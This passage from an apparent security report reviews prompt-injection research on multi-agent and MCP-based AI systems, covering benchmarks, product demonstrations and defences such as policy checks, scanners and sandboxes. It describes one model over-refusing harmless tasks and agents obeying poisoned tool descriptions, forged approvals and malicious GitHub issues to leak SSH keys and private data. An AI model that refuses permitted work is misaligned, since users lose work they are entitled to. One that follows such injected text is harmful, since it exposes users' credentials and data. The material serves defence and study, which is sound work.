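Flash Lite probably had a low attack success rate because it had trouble completing tasks of any kind. That explanation doesn't fit GPT-5.5, which completed the most tasks and never carried out an injected goal. Fable 5 often refused harmless tasks, perhaps because it associated the benchmark with prompt injection. If so, it might be less cautious in ordinary use.

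The study also used a fixed set of attacks, and Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against concluding from GPT-5.5's result that the model is immune. In the competition that Dziemian and colleagues analysed, attackers got even the most resistant model, Claude Opus 4.5, to carry out 13 of the 37 harmful behaviours at least once.

When every agent ran under CaMeL, the attack success rate fell to 0.5% for GPT-4.1, 0.4% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and zero for the other models. All the attacks that still succeeded involved boundary laundering, and none succeeded once the researchers made agents pass data to each other separately from instructions.

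*Adversarial Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines* (Bappy, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) reports much higher rates for GPT-5-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Kimi K2.5. In its ten-agent pipeline, instructions in retrieved content succeeded in 61% to 72% of runs, and attacks that faked a plan, a reviewer's verdict or a whole agent succeeded in 76% to 86%. (The paper lists 20 tasks, but its total of 1,080 attack runs fits 30.) The pipeline included a reviewer, a critic and a final validator, yet it recovered from fewer than 10% of the successful injections through retrieved content.

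Much of the gap between the two studies' success rates comes from how they define success. For retrieved content, Bappy and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the text passed through at least two handoffs without any agent flagging it. Peters-Gill and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the agents did what the attacker wanted. In the attacks with fake plans, verdicts and agents, Bappy and colleagues also supplied part of the compromise. Their rates are better evidence that false content spreads through a pipeline than that private data leaves it.

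Peters-Gill and colleagues found that attack success rates on the same architecture ranged from 0% to 36.1% depending on the model. This is hard to reconcile with Bappy and colleagues' conclusion that vulnerability is a property of the pipeline's architecture rather than of the model. A weak architecture lets injected text reach the models, but the choice of models still affects how often an attack succeeds.

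The evidence on recent models is thin. Of these experiments, only Peters-Gill and colleagues' included models as recent as Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Qiao and colleagues published in October 2026, but most of their multi-agent tests used Llama 3 8B, a small model from 2024, with about five trials each. Shaikh and Montaruli's 13.3% success rate for cross-agent injection comes from a single framework. In *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, Chu (2026) reviewed 116 papers published up to April 2026 and judged multi-agent threats severely under-studied. No benchmark in the survey tested attacks that build up over several sessions, for example through an agent's stored memory.

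### A policy check before execution

A system can still refuse a harmful action after an attacker has fooled the agent that reviews it. Safin, Zisad and colleagues (2026) measured these two outcomes separately in *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines*, using a pipeline of four agents. A Supervisor passes each task along in a fixed order. A Researcher retrieves and summarises documents, a Validator reviews the proposed action, and an Executor carries it out on a sandboxed database of 1,000 email records. Only the Researcher and the Validator call a language model, a 31-billion-parameter version of Gemma 4.

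The Executor's guard requires a signed token, which ties an approval to one task and works only once, and checks the action against a policy. The policy never reads the retrieved documents, so text in them cannot override it.

Safin and colleagues wrote 60 tasks, of which 36 were safe and 24 unsafe, and ran them with three random seeds, for 180 trials per condition. They used two main measures:

Unsafe action rate = unsafe tasks that the Executor carried out ÷ all unsafe tasks

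Judgment bypass rate = unsafe tasks under attack in which the Validator's genuine review was skipped or bypassed ÷ all unsafe tasks under attack

| Attack | Guard | Unsafe action rate | Judgment bypass rate | Safe tasks blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compromised Validator | Off | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Compromised Validator | On | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Forged approval in a document | Off | 0% | 0% | 59.3% |
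| Forged approval in a document | On | 0% | 0% | 49.1% |

The researchers simulated a compromised Validator by replacing it with a routine that forged approvals without calling a model. The 100% judgment bypass rate was therefore built in, and it doesn't measure how often an attacker could fool a reviewing agent. The experiment does show that a check that doesn't depend on the reviewer's judgment can still stop the action when the reviewer fails completely.

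The 0% unsafe action rate also depends on having the right policy. In the main runs, the policy's answers came from the same labels the researchers used to grade the trials, so they could hardly be wrong. The researchers then repeated the attacks with a handwritten list of permitted actions and resources that did not use the labels, and the rate was still 0%. This is better evidence, but the same group wrote both the list and the tasks, and the two agreed in all 60 cases. Policies in real systems have to cover requests that their authors didn't foresee. If the purchasing assistant's policy allowed emails to suppliers, for example, it might also allow emailing one supplier's contract to another.

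In the other attack, the Researcher retrieved a document containing the claim that another agent had already approved the task. The claim caused no unsafe actions, even without the guard, because the Validator treated it as suspicious. But the Validator also rejected about half of the safe tasks. So an attacker who can't trigger a harmful action might still stop much of a team's work.

The share of safe tasks that were blocked fell from 59.3% without the guard (95% confidence interval 52.7% to 65.8%) to 49.1% with it (28.1% to 70.0%). The intervals overlap, and the guard probably didn't cause the drop, since it acts only after the Validator has approved something.

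To reduce the false alarms, Safin and colleagues added an Observer, another call to the same model, which removed claims of prior approval before they reached the Validator. The share of safe tasks blocked fell from 49.1% to 7.4%, but the judgment bypass rate rose from 0% to 4.2% (3 of 72 trials). The guard stopped the resulting actions. Safin and colleagues think the Validator had been too ready to reject tasks in general, and made a few real errors once it began to judge them on their merits. They acknowledge that the forged approval was conspicuous and that a subtler one might get past both the Observer and the Validator.

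### Fourteen routes and four defences

Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, tested more routes into a larger team of agents. The team analysed financial documents and consisted of an orchestrator and five specialist agents for retrieval, code, analysis, compliance and output. They identified 14 attack routes and wrote 50 injections for each. An attack counted as successful if the target agent did something outside its permitted scope, even if nothing leaked.

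The researchers then added four defences. Agents signed their messages and attached a record of where the content came from. A filter at each agent's boundary checked messages for unexpected structure, excessive length and text that looked like instructions. Access rules outside the models limited each agent to the tools for its role. A monitor checked for unusual communication patterns.

| Target of the injection | Routes | No added defence | Signing only | All four defences |
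|---|---|---|---|---|
| User input | 3 | 19% | 19% | 3.8% |
| Tool outputs and descriptions | 4 | 43% | 43% | 4.6% |
| Messages between agents | 4 | 31% | 2.8% | 1.2% |
| The orchestrator's coordination | 3 | 28% | 18% | 3.4% |

Paul and Nandy state that the four defences together reduced the overall success rate from 31.2% to 4.2%. But weighting the final column by the number of routes gives 3.2%:

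(3 × 3.8 + 4 × 4.6 + 4 × 1.2 + 3 × 3.4) ÷ 14 = 3.2

The paper doesn't explain the difference. Either figure would be a large improvement, but neither is much evidence about recent systems. The researchers used GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B, all from 2024, and for each route they reported the highest success rate among the three. The 31% for messages between agents is therefore not an average across models, and it may not be the rate for any one of them.

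The boundary filter inspected every message that entered or left an agent, and it cut the success rate of attacks through tool outputs from 43% to 9.5%. It is puzzling that the filter, used alone, left the rate for messages between agents unchanged at 31%.

Like Safin and colleagues' policy check, the access rules apply regardless of what the model has read. The retrieval agent could not run code even if injected text led it to try. Paul and Nandy report that the rules blocked every attempt they observed to use tools outside an agent's role. But the rules alone did not lower the 31% rate, perhaps because an agent can pass on a harmful message without using a forbidden tool. The injections were again a fixed set, and Paul and Nandy acknowledge that attackers who adapt to the defences may succeed more often.

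### What a signature proves

The two studies seem to disagree about signed messages. In Paul and Nandy's experiment, signing alone cut the success rate between agents by 91%, from 31% to 2.8%. When Safin and colleagues tested the parts of their guard separately, the signed token alone made no difference against the compromised Validator, while the policy alone worked as well as the full guard. (They ran this comparison with only one seed, or 60 trials per condition.)

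The disagreement is largely about what the attacker can do. Safin and colleagues gave the attacker the signing key, so the forged approvals had valid signatures. Paul and Nandy argue that an attacker cannot forge a signature by injecting instructions. Signing is a good defence against an outsider who inserts a message into the channel between two agents or impersonates one of them. It would help against the fake agents in Bappy and colleagues' study, for example, because the pipeline they tested recognised an agent only by its position.

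Prompt injection usually doesn't require a forged signature, though. Suppose the purchasing assistant's sub-agent reads a poisoned news page and includes the hidden instruction in its report. The system signs the report, and the signature is valid because the sub-agent did write it. A signature shows who sent a message and that nobody has altered it since, but not whether the sender was misled or, as Safin and colleagues point out, whether the requested action is allowed.

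This makes Paul and Nandy's 2.8% hard to interpret. Their attacker controls what the agents read but not the agents, so a misled agent should have been able to sign its harmful message. If they inserted test messages without signatures, the receiving agents would have quarantined them, which would explain the low rate. The record of where the content came from may also have helped lower it, but the paper doesn't describe a rule for rejecting messages on that basis.

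The figure is even stranger given that one of the four routes in this group floods an agent with so much text that the agent loses track of its original instructions. This route succeeded 28% of the time without defences, and Paul and Nandy don't list it among the routes that signing prevents. If its success rate had stayed at 28%, the average for the group would have been at least 7%.

Lee and Tiwari tried a simpler label in 2024, which marked a message as coming from another agent. It did not stop the attacks on its own, but it gave strong protection when combined with other defences. Unlike a policy check at execution, such a label relies on the receiving model to treat the message as untrusted.

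Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, from May 2026, warns that a main agent creates a new route for prompt injection if it trusts a sub-agent's output more than a raw tool result because the output came from "us". Sub-agents can make a system safer by reading untrusted content in isolation and returning structured facts instead of raw text. The purchasing assistant's sub-agent, for example, might return only a date, a company name and a category of news, which would leave an attacker little room for instructions. If the sub-agent returns a free-text report instead, then by the rule of thumb from Willison and Bista's exchange, the assistant that reads it should have no more privileges than whoever wrote the news pages behind it.

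## Product demonstrations and code audits of tool and agent trust

Benchmarks leave out much of the product around an agent, such as its approval dialogs, default settings and real permissions. Security companies have tested these by attacking products that people use at work. Three public cases from 2025 involve a coding assistant, the code-hosting service GitHub and the business platform ServiceNow.

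### A private key in a request to add two numbers

The Zurich security company Invariant Labs named tool poisoning in its *MCP Security Notification* (1 April 2025). The researchers connected Cursor, a popular coding assistant, to their own MCP server, which offered a tool for adding two numbers. The tool also had a third parameter for free text, and the tool's description contained instructions to fill that parameter with the contents of two files. These were a configuration file that typically holds credentials for other MCP servers and the user's SSH private key, which lets its holder log in to remote computers as the user. When the user asked for a sum, the agent read both files and passed their contents to the server along with the numbers.

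Cursor asked the user to approve the call, but the dialog showed little more than the tool's name. Even the expanded view left out part of the input, including the key. The user also couldn't see the tool's full description, which contained instructions for the model to talk about arithmetic without mentioning the files. Cursor kept a human in the loop, as the protocol recommends, but the user had no way to tell what they were approving.

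The tool's published code only adds the numbers, so the demonstration ended when the server received the key. If the server runs on the user's own computer, the key still has to get from there to the attacker. In Willison's simplified version, the tool does this by posting the stolen text to an outside website. A sandbox around the server might block that request. If the server is remote, the key has already left the user's computer by the time the server receives it.

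In a second experiment, the researchers connected Cursor to a trusted email server as well as the malicious one. The arithmetic tool's description now gave false rules for using the email tool, and the agent sent every email to the attacker, even when the user had named a different recipient. The attack did not need the arithmetic tool to run, and the change was visible only in the email call's arguments. Attacks that altered arguments this way were also the most successful in MCPTox.

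Invariant Labs named Anthropic, OpenAI and the automation company Zapier among the providers it considered susceptible, but both of its documented experiments used Cursor. It didn't report how many attempts it made, so the experiments show that the attack was possible in a widely used product, but not how reliably it worked.

### Descriptions that change after approval

If the purchasing manager's IT department reviews the currency converter's description, its approval covers only that day's text. The operator of a remote server can change the text later without touching the manager's computer. If the server runs locally, a software update can change the text.

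Invariant Labs demonstrated such a "rug pull" with a server that connects an assistant to the user's WhatsApp account. As Willison recounts, a second, malicious server first offered a harmless tool that supplied a fact of the day, then later replaced the tool's definition with one that changed how the assistant sent WhatsApp messages. The next message went to the attacker's number with the user's message history attached. Cursor displayed the call for approval, but the stolen text was out of view, far to the right, and Cursor hid horizontal scroll bars by default.

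Willison noted that some clients showed users a tool's description at first but didn't tell them when it changed. Software developers know this problem from package indexes, the public collections from which they download code. A package can be useful for months before a new version adds malicious code.

MCP servers can notify clients that their tools have changed. Under the July 2026 revision, summarised in Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), clients can opt in to these notices, and each list of tools must state how long the client may treat it as fresh. Both features help clients avoid unnecessary requests, but neither protects against a rug pull, because the malicious server itself sends the notice and sets the time. To detect a dishonest change, a client has to keep the old description and compare it with the new one.

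### Private data published through GitHub

The second case involved no malicious tool. For *GitHub MCP Exploited* (26 May 2025), researchers at Invariant Labs set up a GitHub account with several private repositories and a public one containing a simple Pac-Man game. They connected the account to Claude Desktop through GitHub's official MCP server. Anyone can report a problem with a public GitHub project by opening an "issue". Posing as an outsider, the researchers opened one on the public repository and put a prompt injection in it.

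The user asked the assistant, which ran on Claude 4 Opus, to look at the public repository's open issues. The assistant read the malicious issue, retrieved information from the private repositories and put it into a pull request (a proposed change to the code) on the public repository. Anyone could then read the name of a private project, the user's salary and the user's plan to move to South America.

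All of the tools were genuine and worked as described. The data left through GitHub, which the agent needed for its task. An allowlist that permits GitHub would permit this leak, since it can't distinguish a wanted pull request from an unwanted one.

Claude Desktop asked for approval of each tool call by default, so a careful user could have stopped the attack. Invariant Labs noted that many users choose "Always Allow" and stop checking. DevClass's *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP* adds that checking every call becomes a burden when people use agents heavily, and that an approval prompt protects them only if they read all the details.

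Invariant Labs recommended giving the agent access only to the repositories it needs, and proposed limiting it to one repository per session. This limit would have blocked the step from the public repository to the private ones. It would also block legitimate work that spans two repositories, which is common.

As part of its response, GitHub (2025) announced in August that its hosted MCP server would scan the inputs of tool calls involving public repositories and block any that contained a recognisable secret, such as an access token. The company acknowledged that this would not stop leaks of other data. A salary or a plan to move abroad has no recognisable format, so the scan would probably have missed everything leaked in the demonstration.

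In December, GitHub (2025) added two measures that limit what the agent reads. The server now removes invisible characters, unsafe HTML and hidden text from issues and pull requests by default, but an injection in visible text can still get through. An optional Lockdown mode stops the agent from seeing content that people without permission to change the code post in public repositories. This mode addresses the demonstrated attack more directly, because the attacker was an outsider.

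Lockdown mode has a serious drawback for an open project, where outsiders report many of the bugs. DevClass called an earlier proposal for such a filter "interesting but crude" for this reason. A flaw in the mode also caused everyone's Lockdown checks to run with the first user's credentials when several people shared one server, according to GitLab's *CVE-2026-48529* (2026).

Invariant Labs had argued that GitHub alone could not fix the vulnerability by changing its server. Lockdown mode suggests that GitHub can do more about this particular route than Invariant Labs implied. But GitHub still cannot fix the broader problem alone, because an agent connected to several services might read the injection in an email and then leak the data through GitHub, and the email would never pass through GitHub's filter.

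### ServiceNow agents that recruit one another

Companies use ServiceNow to manage support tickets and other internal records, and its Now Assist product adds AI agents to this work. In November 2025 the security company AppOmni published an attack by its researcher Aaron Costello in which one of these agents recruited another.

Three default settings made this possible. The language models that ServiceNow offered could find other agents to help with a task. Agents deployed to the same channel automatically joined the same team. Each published agent was "discoverable", so an orchestrator could assign it work. The agents acted with the permissions of the user who started the conversation, unless an administrator had configured them differently.

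Costello created a user who could open tickets but not read other people's. This user opened a ticket with a prompt injection in its description field. An administrator then asked an agent that categorises tickets to process it. That agent could not carry out the injected instructions alone, so the system brought in a second agent that could read and edit records. The second agent copied the text of a confidential ticket into the attacker's ticket, where the attacker could read it.

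ServiceNow's prompt injection protection was on throughout. In other tests, Costello got agents to give a user the administrator role and, where outgoing email was enabled, to email data out.

This is another version of Hardy's confused deputy, much like the database attack in OMNI-LEAK. The access rules stopped the attacker from opening the confidential ticket but let the administrator's agents open it. In the main demonstration, the data moved from one record to another within ServiceNow, so there was no outbound connection for an egress proxy to inspect.

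ServiceNow told AppOmni that the system was working as intended, and it updated its documentation to explain the risks. Its position has some basis because administrators can change the settings involved, but the risky team and discovery settings were the defaults. AppOmni reports that administrators often didn't realise their agents had been grouped together, and The Hacker News (2025) quotes Costello's warning that these settings are "easy to overlook". AppOmni recommends putting agents with different duties in separate teams and requiring a person to approve the actions of powerful tools. According to Costello, the attacks work only when tools can run without such approval.

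### Demonstrations and real attacks

In all three cases, researchers planned the attack and controlled the accounts or test systems, so the AI Agent Index, a catalogue of AI agents and their safety practices, lists the ServiceNow case as risk research, not an incident. A demonstration can't show how often criminals try the same attack or how often they succeed. Researchers also tend to publish the attacks that work, and both Invariant Labs and AppOmni were selling products to prevent the attacks they described.

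The Coalition for Secure AI (2026), an industry group, reported in March that data had already leaked from systems built on MCP and AI agents. A list of known incidents isn't enough to calculate how often attacks succeed. That would also require knowing how many agents encountered an attack and how many successful attacks went unnoticed. The attacks in the Cursor and WhatsApp demonstrations were designed so that the user would not notice them.

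### What agent frameworks check

A code audit can establish whether a product contains a defence at all, which a demonstration can't. Shaikh and Montaruli read the code of the 11 agent frameworks in their experiments and found where each one passes a tool's description to the model. None of the frameworks deliberately checked the text. The twelfth configuration, OpenAI's bare interface, has no framework layer in which to check it.

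The frameworks did not check tool descriptions for instructions, web addresses, encoded text or unusual length. They also had no settings that let developers limit a description's length, allow only approved descriptions or compare a new description with an old one.

Three features looked like defences but addressed other problems. Agno can ask the user to confirm a tool call, but this doesn't reveal that a poisoned description prompted the call. Smolagents can run code in a sandbox, which limits the damage the code can do but not what the model reads. Pydantic AI checks that a tool's parameters have a valid structure, but any text at all is a valid description. (Its refusal to load two tools with the same name did block some attacks, as the benchmark results showed.)

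Shaikh and Montaruli sent five reports to four organisations, which rejected them all. Two went to LangChain, the most downloaded of the frameworks. LangChain replied to the first that its library should pass on information exactly as the MCP server provides it, and was "not the appropriate place for any sort of validation". In the second, they reported that LangChain did not check the arguments of MCP tool calls against the tool's definition. LangChain closed that report as intended behaviour.

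When the maintainers of MCP's software kit received a report about rug pulls, they answered that the host should protect against them by reviewing tool calls, since an attacker would control any notice of a change. They are right about the notice, but the Cursor demonstrations show that reviewing calls works only if the host displays them in full.

Microsoft rejected a report about its AutoGen framework, replying that an attacker would already have to control the MCP server and that AutoGen's documentation describes such servers as trusted. The experiments tested AG2, a separate community project that grew out of AutoGen, so this rejection doesn't concern any of the 12 configurations. Deepset, the company behind Haystack, similarly expected users to vet an MCP server as they would any other outside service, but agreed to explain the risk in its documentation.

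The argument from Microsoft and deepset is strongest for servers that run on the user's own computer without a sandbox. Such a server is an ordinary program, and a malicious one could read the SSH key without involving the model, so poisoning a description gains the attacker little. A remote or sandboxed server can't open the user's files or use the company's email, but a poisoned description may give it access to both through the agent. In that case, trusting a server to convert currencies amounts to trusting it with everything the agent can reach, which few users would expect.

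### Who is placed to act

Shaikh and Montaruli conclude that each layer of the system passes responsibility to another and none accepts it. The current specification doesn't settle who is responsible. In the November 2025 version, Model Context Protocol (2025) advises treating "descriptions of tool behavior such as annotations" as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server, and tells hosts to get the user's consent before calling any tool. The project's list of changes for July 2026 includes none to this guidance.

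The sentence names annotations, such as the read-only hint, but is less clear about a tool's main description. It also doesn't define a trusted server, so a framework that declares every connected server trusted, as AutoGen's documentation does, can follow the rule without checking anything. The developers write on the Model Context Protocol blog that each client decides how far to trust annotations, and might rely on them more if it has reason to trust the server. The protocol also has no means of enforcing its advice, as stated in a passage of the specification that *Tool Metadata Poisoning* quotes.

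Each party could do part of the work:

- The model's developer can train it to ignore malicious descriptions. The large differences between models in the benchmarks suggest that this can help a great deal, but Shaikh and Montaruli note that no developer contractually guarantees resistance, and an update could weaken it.
- The framework or host application receives every description before the model does. It can store the text, compare versions and show users what has changed. The host also designs the approval dialog.
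- A registry that lists MCP servers can verify who published them and inspect any code they submit. It has less insight into a remote server, whose operator can change the code at any time.
- The user decides which servers to install and what the agent may access, but often can't see the descriptions or notice when they change.

The host seems best placed to make the basic checks, because it has both the text and the user's attention. LangChain's objection is reasonable for a library, since altering descriptions unasked could break other developers' applications, but it isn't a reason not to offer a check that developers can turn on. *Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, guidance published by the US National Security Agency in May 2026, likewise placed the burden on careful implementation, clearer specifications and validation tools.

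### Pinning and comparing descriptions

The simplest check is to pin a server, which means fixing the version the client will accept. Pinning needs a package with a version number, so it suits servers that run on the user's computer. With a remote server, the client can instead store a hash of each tool description, a short code that changes whenever the text does. If the hash no longer matches, the client can block the tool until someone reviews it.

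Invariant Labs recommends such checks, as do Shaikh and Montaruli. A hash would have exposed the switched WhatsApp description, but not the arithmetic tool in the first Cursor demonstration, which was malicious from the start. A hash also covers only the description, so a remote server could keep the same text and change what it does with the data it receives.

Comparing a tool description with its earlier version shows whether it has changed but not whether the change is harmful, so someone has to review every honest update too. Shaikh and Montaruli did not measure how well change detection works in practice.

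### Scanning for suspicious text

The researchers tested a scanner that examines a tool's description when the client first loads it. The scanner needs only the text and uses fixed rules instead of a language model, so it is fast and takes little compute. It looks for wording typical of instructions, encoded text, and descriptions longer than 500 characters. They ran it on the descriptions from their 45 attack scenarios and on 125 benign descriptions from ten public servers.

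| Check | Attack scenarios rejected | Benign descriptions flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Wording typical of instructions | 20 of 45 (44.4%) | 6 of 125 (4.8%) |
| Encoded text | 0 of 45 | 1 of 125 (0.8%) |
| More than 500 characters | 2 of 45 (4.4%) | 3 of 125 (2.4%) |
| Any of the three | 20 of 45 (44.4%) | 9 of 125 (7.2%) |

The first check alone would have caught the same 20 scenarios as all three together, with three fewer false alarms, at least on this set of attacks.

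Some of the 25 scenarios that got past the scanner had their instructions outside the tool description, for example in a tool's result. Others used another language, invisible characters or the tone of a company policy. None of these attacks was designed to evade this scanner, so someone who knew its rules could probably get more attacks past it.

Six of the nine false alarms came from descriptions that mentioned another tool for a good reason, such as to recommend it for a particular kind of file. Tool descriptions are hard to filter because their purpose is to steer the model. Two of the toolsets on GitHub's server contain 27 tools between them, so with a false alarm rate of 7.2%, a user who loaded both would get about two false alarms before doing any work. Users who get used to dismissing false alarms may dismiss a real one.

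### Comparing a description with the code

A tool description that requires access to a private key looks more suspicious if the tool's code only adds numbers. Song, Dai and Tao (2026), in *Aligning Tool Descriptions and Implementations to Detect Prompt Injections in LLM Agents*, built a detector on this idea. A language model first summarises what the code does, without relying on the description. It then compares the description with this summary and flags any instruction or behaviour that the code doesn't support.

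The researchers tested the method on 377 poisoned tools and 126 benign ones. With the best of five models, Qwen3-14B, it classified 93.8% of them correctly. They report that it missed 3.5% of the poisoned tools and wrongly flagged 12.7% of the benign ones, but their error counts (16 missed attacks and 15 false alarms) give 4.2% and 11.9%. Because three quarters of the tools were poisoned, a detector that flagged every tool would have been about 75% accurate.

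Access to the code seemed to help. A detector that asked a language model about the description alone caught every attack but flagged 91.3% of the benign tools. PromptArmor, another detector without access to the code, flagged only 1.6% of the benign tools but missed 60.7% of the attacks. Song and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't entirely fair, because their method had more information. Their method's accuracy also depended heavily on the model, and fell to 23.1% with Vicuna-7B, an older and weaker one.

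Most of the false alarms came from benign tools whose code did less than described. Many of these tools were simplified examples that only simulated a function, so the false-alarm rate for real software could be lower. It could also be higher, because honest descriptions often include advice that has no counterpart in the code. The 7.2% for Shaikh and Montaruli's scanner was measured on different tools, so the two rates aren't directly comparable.

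The method needs the tool's source code, which the operator of a remote server usually doesn't provide. It also assumes that the code is harmless. If the code sends the user's files to a stranger and the description includes this step, the two match and the tool passes. An attacker could also try to mislead the detector with false comments in the code, an attack that Song and colleagues did not test.

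### Tracing a call back to a description

Another method lets the model read the description and examines the tool call it then produces. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *MINDGUARD*, use the model's attention values, numbers that indicate how strongly each piece of output draws on each piece of the input. From these they estimate how much the user's request and each tool's description influenced the call. They then calculate a ratio for every tool that the model did not call:

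Anomaly ratio = influence of the uncalled tool's description ÷ (influence of the user's request + influence of the called tool's description)

If the assistant is about to email the supplier's contract and the currency converter's description strongly influences that call, the ratio will be high. MindGuard then flags the call before it runs and names the converter as the likely source.

The team, which includes several of MCPTox's authors, tested MindGuard on attacks from that benchmark with five small open models, running two of them both with and without step-by-step reasoning. MindGuard's average precision was 94% to 99% when the harmless calls came from conversations without any poisoned tool. Average precision summarises how well the detector separates harmful calls from harmless ones across all thresholds, not the share of alarms that were correct. It ranged from 82% to 98% when the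 harmless calls came from conversations where a poisoned description was present but had not affected them. For the attacks it detected, MindGuard identified the right tool 95% to 100% of the time.

An operator has to choose a threshold. With Qwen3-8B at the strictest setting tested, MindGuard caught 91.2% of the harmful calls, though there were only 68, and flagged none of the harmless calls from clean conversations. At the most lenient setting, it caught all the harmful calls but flagged 7.5% of the harmless calls from clean conversations and 38.9% of those made with a poisoned description present.

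MindGuard adds less than a second per call and doesn't need the tool's code, but it needs the model's attention values. Companies that run their own models and people who use open ones can get these values, while a business that reaches a closed model through an online service would depend on the provider to run the check. Attention is also an imperfect guide to what caused a model's decision. Wang and colleagues argue that an attacker would struggle to influence a call without leaving a trace, but they offer no proof and did not test attackers who were trying to avoid leaving one.

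The ratio covers only the descriptions of uncalled tools, so it would not have flagged the GitHub attack, in which the injected text arrived in a tool's result. Wang and colleagues also left out calls to the poisoned tool itself because they expected ordinary permission systems to catch them. In the first Cursor demonstration, MindGuard might have flagged the agent reading the key file. But the agent then sent the key in a call to the poisoned tool, and the permission system was a dialog that didn't show the key.

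## What sandboxes, allowlists and egress proxies check by design

A sandbox or an egress proxy enforces the same limits whether or not anyone recognises an attack, whereas an approval dialog or a detector helps only if a person or a program does. In an internal exercise in February 2026, a researcher at Anthropic tricked a colleague into running a malicious prompt in Claude Code, the company's coding agent. In 24 of 25 repeat runs, the agent read a file of cloud credentials and sent them to an outside address. The instructions came from the user and looked routine, so a classifier that compares the agent's actions with the user's wishes had no mismatch to detect. Anthropic concluded that only limits on the agent's access to files and the network would have stopped the attack.

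### Three kinds of sandbox

To open a file or a network connection, a program must make a system call, which is a request to the kernel, the core of the operating system. Sandboxes differ mainly in what they place between the program and the computer's own kernel.

With process isolation, a program uses the ordinary kernel but has fewer rights. *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) describes a Linux version. Before an agent's command starts, Sandlock gives the kernel fixed rules about which folders the command may read or change and which network ports it may use. The command cannot reach the user's files outside those folders, including any SSH keys. A supervisor outside the sandbox decides anything that depends on what the command does later, such as whether it may connect to a particular address. Sandlock starts in about 6 milliseconds, compared with about 300 for a Docker container, which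 matters for an agent that runs dozens of short commands a minute. A flaw in the kernel could still let the command escape, and Sandlock is not designed to stop attacks that exploit such flaws.

A container gives a program its own view of files, processes and networks, but all the containers on a computer share one kernel. A product called gVisor adds a second kernel, which runs as an ordinary program and handles the container's system calls. Code in the container then has much less contact with the real kernel, though programs that make many system calls run more slowly. Anthropic uses gVisor containers on its own servers to run the code that Claude writes in its chat service, so that code never runs on the user's computer.

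A virtual machine has its own kernel and runs on simulated hardware. An attacker who controls the whole machine still has to break the software that simulates the hardware to reach the host computer. *Tracekit Box* (Ghosh, 2026) describes an open-source system that gives each agent job a virtual machine without a network card. Commands, connections and finished work can pass only through a few channels that the host controls. An agent with full control of the virtual machine therefore can't switch off the egress proxy or go around it.

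A sandbox does not protect the files a user shares with it. If the purchasing manager shares the contract folder with a virtual machine, the assistant can read the contract. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, runs code in a virtual machine that can access the workspace folder the user selected and little else on the computer, but an agent redirected by prompt injection can still damage or leak that folder's contents.

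A sandbox may also surround only part of the agent. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code's sandbox covers shell commands. The tools that read files and fetch web pages follow separate permission rules, so the sandbox's list of allowed domains doesn't limit the web-fetching tool. MCP servers on the user's computer run with the user's full access. The sandbox is off by default. When it is on, Claude Code still runs commands without it if the sandbox fails to start, and the model can request to retry a blocked command outside the sandbox. Users and administrators can disable both fallbacks, or run all of Claude Code inside a container or virtual machine.

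### Keeping credentials outside

An agent often needs a password or key to use a service, and injected text can make it reveal anything it can read. Tracekit Box gives the agent a random placeholder instead of the real key. The agent puts the placeholder in its request, and the proxy on the host replaces it with the key. The proxy does this only in requests to the exact hosts the user has named, and only in the part of the request where the key belongs. If the agent sends the placeholder to an attacker, the attacker gets a useless string. Ghosh's proxy also removes the real key from the service's responses, in case the service repeats it.

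Tool servers can do the same job. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026) proposes that tool servers hold the credentials and never include them in their results. The purchasing assistant could then ask the document server to send an email, and the assistant would not need to know the mail password.

This prevents theft of the key but not misuse. If a poisoned description persuades the assistant to email the contract to a stranger, the document server will act as a confused deputy, logging in and sending it. A placeholder cannot replace the contract as well, because the assistant has to read the contract to do its work.

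### One request through a default-deny network

A default-deny network refuses every connection that no rule allows. Suppose the company lets the purchasing assistant save price comparisons to an online storage service. In Tracekit Box, the request to save a file would go through these steps:

1. The agent's program gives the proxy the service's hostname and a port number. It cannot look up the hostname itself.
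2. The proxy finds the hostname on the allowlist and looks up its numerical address through the Domain Name System (DNS), the internet's directory of names. It refuses addresses on private networks and those of cloud metadata services, which can hand out credentials.
3. A separate program, which the agent can't reach, applies its own policy and signs a record of the decision.
4. The proxy connects to the address it has just checked.
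5. The agent's program begins an encrypted connection using TLS, the protocol behind secure websites. Its first message names the server in readable form, and the proxy closes the connection if that name differs from the approved one.

If the hostname isn't on the allowlist, the proxy holds the request for up to two minutes while a person decides whether to allow it. The proxy doesn't look up the hostname before that decision, because a lookup sends the name to outside servers.

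After step 5, the proxy can pass the encrypted data along. It can then check the hostname, the port and roughly how much data passes, but not what the service is being asked to do. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code's built-in proxy works this way and allows or blocks connections by hostname without decrypting them. Docker's sandboxes for agents also filter by domain without inspecting the content.

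The alternative is to decrypt the traffic. The proxy presents its own certificate in place of the service's, and opens a second encrypted connection to the real service. Programs in the sandbox have to trust the proxy's certificate for this to work. The proxy can then read four more things:

- the method, which indicates whether the request fetches or sends something
- the path, the part of the web address after the hostname, which usually identifies a function or a file
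- the credential, which identifies the account
- the content

*Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) describes a proxy of this kind, built for training teams of agents. The proxy checks each request's host, path and method against an ordered list of rules and refuses anything that no rule allows. The rules can also change during a job. One set lets the system install software, and a stricter set replaces it before the agent's first command. The switch closes every connection the old rules had allowed, so the agent can't inherit one.

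Reading the content isn't enough for a proxy to determine whether it should leave. Tracekit Box searches the traffic it decrypts for known keys, including several encoded forms. Like GitHub's secret scan, this search would miss a supplier's contract, which the agent can also summarise or translate. Ghosh states that the system controls whom an agent may talk to, "not what it says".

### The same upload under three policies

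Suppose injected text makes the assistant upload the supplier's contract to the approved storage service with the attacker's key. The file would arrive in the attacker's account. The table shows how three policies would treat this request and an upload of the same file to the company's own account.

| | Hostname only | Hostname, method and path | Hostname and required credential |
|---|---|---|---|
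| Hostname | Checked | Checked | Checked |
| Method and path | Hidden by encryption | Checked | Readable, not checked |
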